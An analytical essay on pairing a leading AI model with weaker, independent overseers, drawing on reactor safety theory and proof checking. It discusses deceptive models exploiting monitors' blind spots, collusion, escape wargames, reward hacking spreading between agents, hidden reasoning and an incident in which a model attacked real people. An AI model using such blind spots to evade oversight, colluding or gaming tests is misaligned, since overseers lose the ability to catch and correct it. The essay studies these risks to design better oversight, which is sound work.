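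A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Another minister later said that the secondary system used established British technology (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Nuclear inspectors would not allow fuel into the reactor until they had assessed the safety case.

The primary and secondary systems monitor the reactor at the same time, and either can shut it down alone, so the more capable system can't prevent the simpler one from doing so.

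Regulators may hold the simpler system to a higher standard than the main one. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor design as having a hard-wired backup in safety class 1 and a main protection system in the less demanding class 2. Littlewood and Rushby cite similar guidance for aircraft, under which a system can meet the highest level of assurance, A, with a main channel built only to level C if the simple monitor checking that channel meets level A.

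### A channel simple enough to be possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it would never fail at its critical task, however long it ran. Engineers can't be certain that a channel is perfect, so they estimate the probability that it is imperfect.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

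probability that the system fails ≤ probability that A fails and B is imperfect = p_A × p_B.

They can multiply the two probabilities because whether B has a flaw is settled before any demand arrives. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but that doesn't change whether B has a flaw. With two ordinary channels, A's failure on a hard demand makes B's failure on it more likely, which is why Littlewood and Miller's formula needs a covariance.

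If A fails on one demand in 1,000 (p_A = 0.001) and B has a 1% probability of being flawed (p_B = 0.01), the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands, which is a hundredfold improvement on A alone. If B were instead an ordinary channel that fails on one demand in 100, no improvement would be guaranteed, because B might fail on every demand that A does. The system would then fail on one demand in 1,000, as often as A alone.

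The bound averages over two possibilities, that the simple channel is flawed and that it is not. If 100 stations each had a separately developed simple channel with a 1% chance of being flawed, about 99 would never have a joint failure. Under the pessimistic assumption, the remaining station would fail on one demand in 1,000.

The product is valid only if engineers have evidence for both numbers. Littlewood and Rushby think that testing the complex channel under realistic conditions can show failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Evidence that the simple channel is perfect comes from proof, analysis and failure-free testing. If that channel fails even once in the final tests, it is not perfect and the developers must replace it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also limit the bound to cases where the second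 channel is simple enough that it could be perfect.

Doubts about one channel must also be independent of doubts about the other. If engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add 0.00001 for causes of failure common to both, which raises the total to about 0.00002. Improving the channels could then halve the total at most.

Both channels also have to cover the demand. Sizewell B's secondary protects only against the more likely faults. Suppose it doesn't cover one demand in 100, and the primary fails on one in 1,000 of those. These demands would add 0.00001 to the system's failure probability, raising it from about 0.00002 to about 0.00003.

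The system also needs a safe state that either channel can bring about alone. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a simple channel on an aircraft usually raises an alarm and leaves another system or the pilots to respond. A second channel also adds its own false alarms, which the product does not limit.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a dangerous false alarm on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and was rolling that fast. The alarm caused an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but its rule was a poor test of whether the equipment had failed.

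The designers of the Airbus A340 gave a simple fuel monitor too little authority. In 2005, two engines on an A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The monitor could warn of low fuel separately from the two main fuel computers, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both of them had failed. One was still classed as healthy even though its commands were not reaching the pumps, so the warning was blocked. Investigators recommended that the monitor should always be able to trigger the warning.

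### Why a trailing AI model is a different kind of backup

In these designs, the less capable channel is more dependable because it does a narrower job that engineers can verify. A weaker AI model, however, attempts the same broad job as the stronger one. Even if it has fewer parameters, nobody can specify exactly what it should do with every request or prove that it always does so.

Any current language model almost certainly fails on some input within such a broad job, so its probability of imperfection is about 1. If the leading model fails on one input in 1,000, Littlewood and Rushby's bound is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which is the leading model's own failure rate. The trailing model may still help, but an operator has to measure how often both models fail on the same inputs.

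Fixed rules fit the engineering pattern better. A short program can block any payment above a set amount, or stop an AI agent from deleting files outside one folder, and engineers can examine every line of it. A payment limit can't detect fraud in smaller payments. Tests on code are also dependable, but only for the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a simple program can check the proof.

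### A small program that checks a 111-page proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write proofs for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects a proof by checking that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel doesn't need to be able to find a proof in order to check it.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the exponent describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations, and Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969. By 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

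The 111-page paper shows that a matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 could shrink certain networks below the minimum size that another part of the proof establishes. Judging that argument takes an expert in the field, but the statement that Lean checks is short and readable. It defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, requires the exact matrix product, and states that the best achievable exponent is 9/4. OpenAI packaged it for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the given statement from Lean's three standard axioms.

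Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and ran it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. Someone who trusts the checkers can read the short statement and skip the proof.

The checker's task stays the same however capable the prover is. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean also checked OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. 10,000 AI agents had found the result. Results without a formal proof are riskier. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three such papers in October after someone found a sign error.

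The kernel is itself only possibly perfect. Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026 report a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. One protection is to use several kernels. A 2026 presentation by Lean's developers lists independent ones written in C++, Rust and Lean, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. This is close to the original setting of N-version programming, in which small programs all do the same well-defined job. But the protection is incomplete. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false proof that got past both the official kernel and a slightly outdated independent one, through two unrelated bugs.

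Littlewood and Rushby's bound still applies if someone deliberately submits false proofs. In the worst case p_A is 1, and the chance that a false proof gets through is at most p_B, the chance that the checker has a flaw. This holds even if the prover is clever enough to find any flaw, because the bound is calculated as if a flawed checker always fails when it is needed.

### The statement to be proved

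A proof checker can't verify that the statement expresses what people meant. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that a successful check can certify the wrong theorem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes how this can happen when a model rewrites a problem as an easier one and proves that without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator can stop a model from changing the statement once people have chosen it, but they still have to state the problem correctly.

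Even the matrix result has a small gap of this kind, because the paper's main theorem allows programs to divide and the Lean version doesn't. Only a person who knows the subject can see that the gap is harmless. Maier explains that it makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite number systems can avoid division without changing the exponent.

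Software projects have had the same trouble with specifications. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, three teams wrote programs to shut down a reactor. Of the 104 faults found, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing caught most of the other faults but only two of these 12, so specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained. In another experiment, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault that researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements.

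Matrix multiplication has an exact definition that fits on a page, but sound medical advice and sensible research plans have no such definition. A fixed rule can check that a recommended dose is below the legal maximum, but a doctor, or another model that may itself be wrong, has to judge whether the patient should take the drug at all.

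## Whether a weaker independent overseer is worth having when the leader may deceive

Honest mistakes occur wherever a model is weak, but a model that intends a fault can choose where to put it. Suppose ten kinds of fault are equally common in honest work, and a checker always catches nine of them and never the tenth. It catches 90% of honest mistakes. If a deceptive leading model knows which kind the checker misses, it can use only that kind and never be caught. If it doesn't know, it has to guess, and the checker still catches it nine times in ten. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how often an overseer would catch a model that has studied it.

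A leading model can predict what a copy of itself would notice more easily than what any other overseer would, because it can reread its own work and look for anything suspicious. A copy may also share the aim that led the leader to introduce a fault deliberately, so it might recognise the fault and approve it anyway. Designers of N-version systems never had to allow for this, because a faulty program can't recognise another program's fault and decide to let it through.

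A model from another lineage is harder for the leader to predict and less likely to share the leader's aims. But if its developer is behind, it is worse at finding faults. An operator may have to choose between a strong checker from the leader's lineage and a weaker one from outside it.

### Ability against independence

Suppose a checker never flags a fraction s of the leading model's faults, because it shares the blind spot or the goal behind them. If it detects a fraction t of the rest, it catches t(1 − s) of all the faults.

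| Checker | Faults it shares (s) | Share of the rest it detects (t) | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the leader's lineage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Weaker, from another lineage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Weaker still, from another lineage | 0.2 | 0.35 | 28% |

The outside checker matches the strong one at t = 0.4. It can be half as good at detection because it doesn't share 80% of the faults, compared with 40% for the strong checker.

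All of these numbers are invented. Researchers have estimated something like t in experiments where they told models to deceive, but nobody has measured s for deliberate faults. Measuring it would require a collection of faults that leading models had committed on purpose, and a way to tell whether a checker had missed a fault or deliberately let it pass. The nearest substitute is the similarity of models' unintentional errors, which may be a poor one because two models can make the same arithmetic mistakes and still have different goals.

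A value of 0.6 for s can also describe two different situations. If the strong checker shares a random 60% of faults, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of ten deceptions. If there is instead a 60% chance that it shares the leading model's aim and lets every deception pass, its chance of catching at least one is about 40%, and further deceptions wouldn't raise it.

If s is the chance of a shared aim, the outside checker has an 80% chance of catching at least one of the ten attempts when t = 0.5 and a 79% chance when t = 0.35. Independence matters far more than ability over many attempts, as long as the leading model doesn't learn what the outside checker misses, but the two matter equally in a single decisive act.

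An operator who can run both checkers doesn't have to choose. Suppose the strong checker shares with the leader every fault that the outside checker does, and the two otherwise detect faults independently. Together they catch 56% of faults if the outside checker has t = 0.5 and 49% if it has t = 0.35, compared with 32% for the strong checker alone. So an outside checker that does worse than the strong one on its own is still worth adding, if the operator can handle its extra false alarms.

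### Four games between overseers and deceivers

The best evidence on how t changes with the capability gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping its control. Each model got two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

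1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
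|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a program with a hidden fault | Both sides improve, the model hiding the fault faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | Monitors improve, the escaping AI stays about level | 9.4% |

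The last column is an estimate for a chain of overseers, not a count of games won. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches a model 400 points above the first. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the result for chains of one to twenty steps and kept the best, so overseeing the final model in a single step would do no better on their fitted ratings.

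The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In the other three games, oversight fails about nine times in ten. But a gap of 400 points is large, meaning that people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about ten of eleven comparisons. The estimated success rates are generally higher for smaller gaps.

Some details are more encouraging for weak overseers. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models got past the weakest auditors barely half the time. Stronger models did better mainly because their altered programs were more likely to still work, as the rules required. Among the backdoors that worked, auditors were no more likely to miss those from stronger models. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight tasks that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and where extra ability helps the overseer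 more than the deceiver.

The games are simple, and the models deceived because they were instructed to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and role-playing an AI that escapes is very different from actually escaping. The ratings also don't distinguish between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different developers, so they provide evidence about t but not about s.

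### Small judges and larger deceptive agents

A weak judge can do much better if it has less to decide. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model break a user's instructions into small factual questions and answer them from the record of an agent's actions. A formal program then checked whether those answers satisfied all the instructions.

In one of their examples, an agent books a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a rule that the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total is within the budget, but the dates break the rule. A judge that reads the whole record may miss the one-day difference, while the formal program will catch it if the program has the right dates.

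The main test of weak judges used four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both judges and agents. For each size of agent, the judges saw 200 honest records and 200 in which the agent had invented results to hide its failure at a task, so guessing would be right half the time. Without formal checks, the judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. With formal checks, it stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the smallest judge was right about the largest agent more than 90% of the time.

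Using a better judge seems to have helped much less than adding formal checks. In another test of the same kinds of deception, Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, was right about the largest Qwen agent only 63% of the time without formal checks and 94% with them. On a different benchmark, about following detailed delivery and travel instructions, formal checks raised accuracy on that agent only from 59% to 64%. The benefit probably depends on whether the deception leaves a contradiction in the record.

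The formal program guarantees only the logic. A language model still chooses the questions and reads the answers from the record, and Zhou, Sheng and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to those steps. The verdicts they treated as correct came from a vote of three leading models, so a deception that fooled all three would be labeled honest. Since every judge and agent in the weak-judge test came from one model family, the results don't show whether a judge from another family would do better or worse.

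### Whether different models would collude

Some researchers think differences between models are themselves a source of safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding against people even if nobody can trust any one of them, and he repeated the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. According to Drexler, collusion becomes harder as the participants grow in number and differ more in capability, knowledge and role. It is also harder when one defector can ruin the plot, when participants can't communicate freely, when each decision stands alone, and when they don't know one another's circumstances.

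These conditions mostly match what a careful operator would want anyway. Several models propose answers, others look for faults, and any one critic can expose a deception. A weaker model from another lineage suits this arrangement because it only has to be different and raise objections. Suppose each of three outside critics would collude with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, all three collude 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for three copies of one critic that always make the same choice.

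However, critics need to be able to find faults as well as be willing to object. If each of the three independent critics catches only 28% of faults, as in the last row of the first table, together they catch 63%.

The main objection is that very capable models might be able to conspire without communicating. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a hypothetical in which humans supervise several such models, each with different aims. Each model knows that the others reason much as it does, so if it decides to conspire and then share the gains fairly, it can expect the others to decide the same.

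That argument requires each model to predict the others accurately, which a much weaker overseer probably couldn't do. A capability gap may therefore prevent this kind of collusion. But a leading model doesn't need the cooperation of an overseer it can fool, and a larger gap makes the overseer easier to fool. Drexler's case is most convincing for critics that differ from the leading model but aren't much weaker.

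### Cheating that spreads

Models can also lose their independence without planning to collude. In a *PNAS Nexus* paper described by King's College London, researchers argue for diversity among AI agents partly because agents can influence one another without central control. This influence can also spread bad behaviour.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When agents running that model worked in teams and saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model in the study and in two open models.

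Cheating can spread among agents even when an overseer catches almost every case. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Hiding rejected work from other agents would help.

The one clear exception to the spread was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that lineages can differ in honesty on the same task, and an outside overseer is meant to make use of that difference. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an operator can't assume that one lineage is always more honest.

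The experiments also give a reason to include an honest model that isn't especially capable. In one of them, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Every task was a programming problem. The large networks consisted of copies of one model, so they don't show how readily cheating spreads between different developers' models.

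Honest agents may also lack the power to act. According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24% of the agents in a 2026 Google DeepMind study of a research swarm audited false proofs, warned others or filed complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to exploit a task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

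Models from different developers can also share a bad habit without learning it from each other. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The effect was strongest in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other developers' models. An overseer with the same tendency might accept the leader's claim that its targets are simulated, which would raise s for faults of this kind.

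### Whether a weak overseer gives false assurance

A weak overseer can do harm if people take the absence of a warning as approval. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading model is being deceptive on an important task, and the overseer catches 28% of deceptions and never raises a false alarm. If the overseer flags nothing, the chance of deception falls only to 7.4%, so an operator who then trusts the leading model still takes most of the original risk.

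The operator may then give the leading model more to do. With a catch rate of 28%, the number of undetected deceptions rises if opportunities for deception increase by more than about 39%. With a catch rate of 40%, the limit is 67%. An operator that let the model run twice as many sensitive tasks because of the oversight would be worse off in both cases.

A correct warning helps little if the recipient can't act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell a used car to another while hiding a failing transmission. A third model, with only two billion parameters, read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. With these warnings, buyers walked away more often, but the less capable ones often still accepted a bad deal. Telling the seller about the monitor changed its behaviour but didn't end the concealment.

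That monitor depended on reading the seller's reasoning, and this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one leading AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

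The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

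In a simulated test with a monitor that saw only actions, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape a restricted environment succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from the weakest environment and a version without safeguards, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

These changes probably hurt weak overseers most. A strong overseer may be able to work out what an action is for, but a weaker one relies more on the leading model's explanation. If that explanation is missing or incomplete, t falls. In the invented example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.35 made the outside checker the worse choice.

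The best reply is that false assurance comes from how people use an overseer, which they can change. An operator can measure the overseer's catch rate on planted faults, report that rate with every verdict, and decide what the leading model may do as if the overseer didn't exist. Anything the overseer catches is then a gain, offset only by its false alarms. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and the monitor in its test caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

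This reply depends on discipline that companies may not have. A company that pays for an overseer will usually expect to be allowed to do more in return.

### Whether only near-peers should oversee each other

If weak overseers miss too much, an operator could use only overseers that are nearly as capable as the leading model. A near-peer from another lineage has a high t and may have a low s. The results from the four games and the Qwen judges support this choice, because oversight got worse as the capability gap widened. A near-peer can also follow the leading model's work even when it is poorly explained.

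However, the operator also has to trust the near-peer. A model capable enough to catch the leading model's deceptions is also capable enough to deceive people, and it can predict and join a conspiracy more easily than a weak model can. If the operator relies on a weaker model to oversee the near-peer, and on a still weaker one to oversee that model, the result is the kind of chain that Engels and colleagues studied.

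Under their formula, overseeing a stronger model through intermediate models is safer than overseeing it directly only when the task already favours the overseer by enough. Suppose a trusted overseer faces a target 400 points stronger, and skill at the oversight task rises point for point with general ability. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, a direct attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Going through a model halfway between gives two steps with a 76% chance each, or 58% for both. If the task favours neither side at equal ability, a direct attempt succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps with a 24% chance each both succeed only 6% of the time.

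A rule that allowed only near-peers would also leave very few overseers. These would belong to direct competitors, so the leading developer would have to let a rival's model read its model's work, including confidential research. A weaker open-weight model can run on the developer's own computers, so nothing leaks to a competitor. Because its weights are open, outsiders can study it in advance, but so can the leading model, which is a real disadvantage if the leading model is deceptive.

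Near-peers are probably the better choice for judging difficult work as a whole, but weaker models could still be used for narrower jobs, such as answering the small factual questions in a formal check or warning a person about a broken rule.

### Whether deployment should wait

A developer whose model is too far ahead for any outside model to check could delay its release until another lineage catches up. The argument for waiting is that a successful deception may be permanent, unlike the delay. If both lineages improve at the same rate, the wait is about as long as the lag between them. In autumn 2026, when the top places changed hands every few weeks, waiting would have cost a few weeks of sales. It also spares the developer from choosing between a strong checker that may share the leader's aims and an independent one that can't follow its work.

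The wait would protect people only from what happens after release. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test, and developers use new models internally long before they sell them. To protect people before release, a developer would also have to delay its own use of the model, including any use in building the next one. The wait would then be a much greater burden, especially if the model was speeding up the company's research.

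Such a rule could also reward the wrong behaviour. The leader couldn't release its model until a rival had built something comparable, so safety would depend on the rival advancing quickly. A rival could hold up the leader by withholding its best model. Unless a government enforced the rule on everyone, a developer that ignored it would gain the market the others had given up.

A developer that waits for a more capable outside model may also find it hard to tell when one is good enough. Skill at proving theorems is only weakly related to skill at judging proofs, which suggests that a model could match the leading model on benchmarks and still miss its deceptions. The developer could test for this directly by planting faults in the leading model's work and counting how many the outside model finds. If it found all of 29 planted faults, the developer could be 95% confident that its catch rate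 on such faults was at least 90%. But the leading model may choose faults that the people running the test didn't think to plant.

Asking the leading model to produce the faults itself has another weakness, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A deceptive model could make its faults easy to find during the test and harder to find afterwards.

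A developer could avoid much of the downside of waiting by delaying only some uses. It could release the model for work that formal proofs, fixed limits or reliable tests can check, since the checker's ability then matters much less. It could hold back uses where a single undetected deception might do irreversible harm and the only check is another model's assessment, such as unsupervised control of critical infrastructure or of the training of the model's successor.
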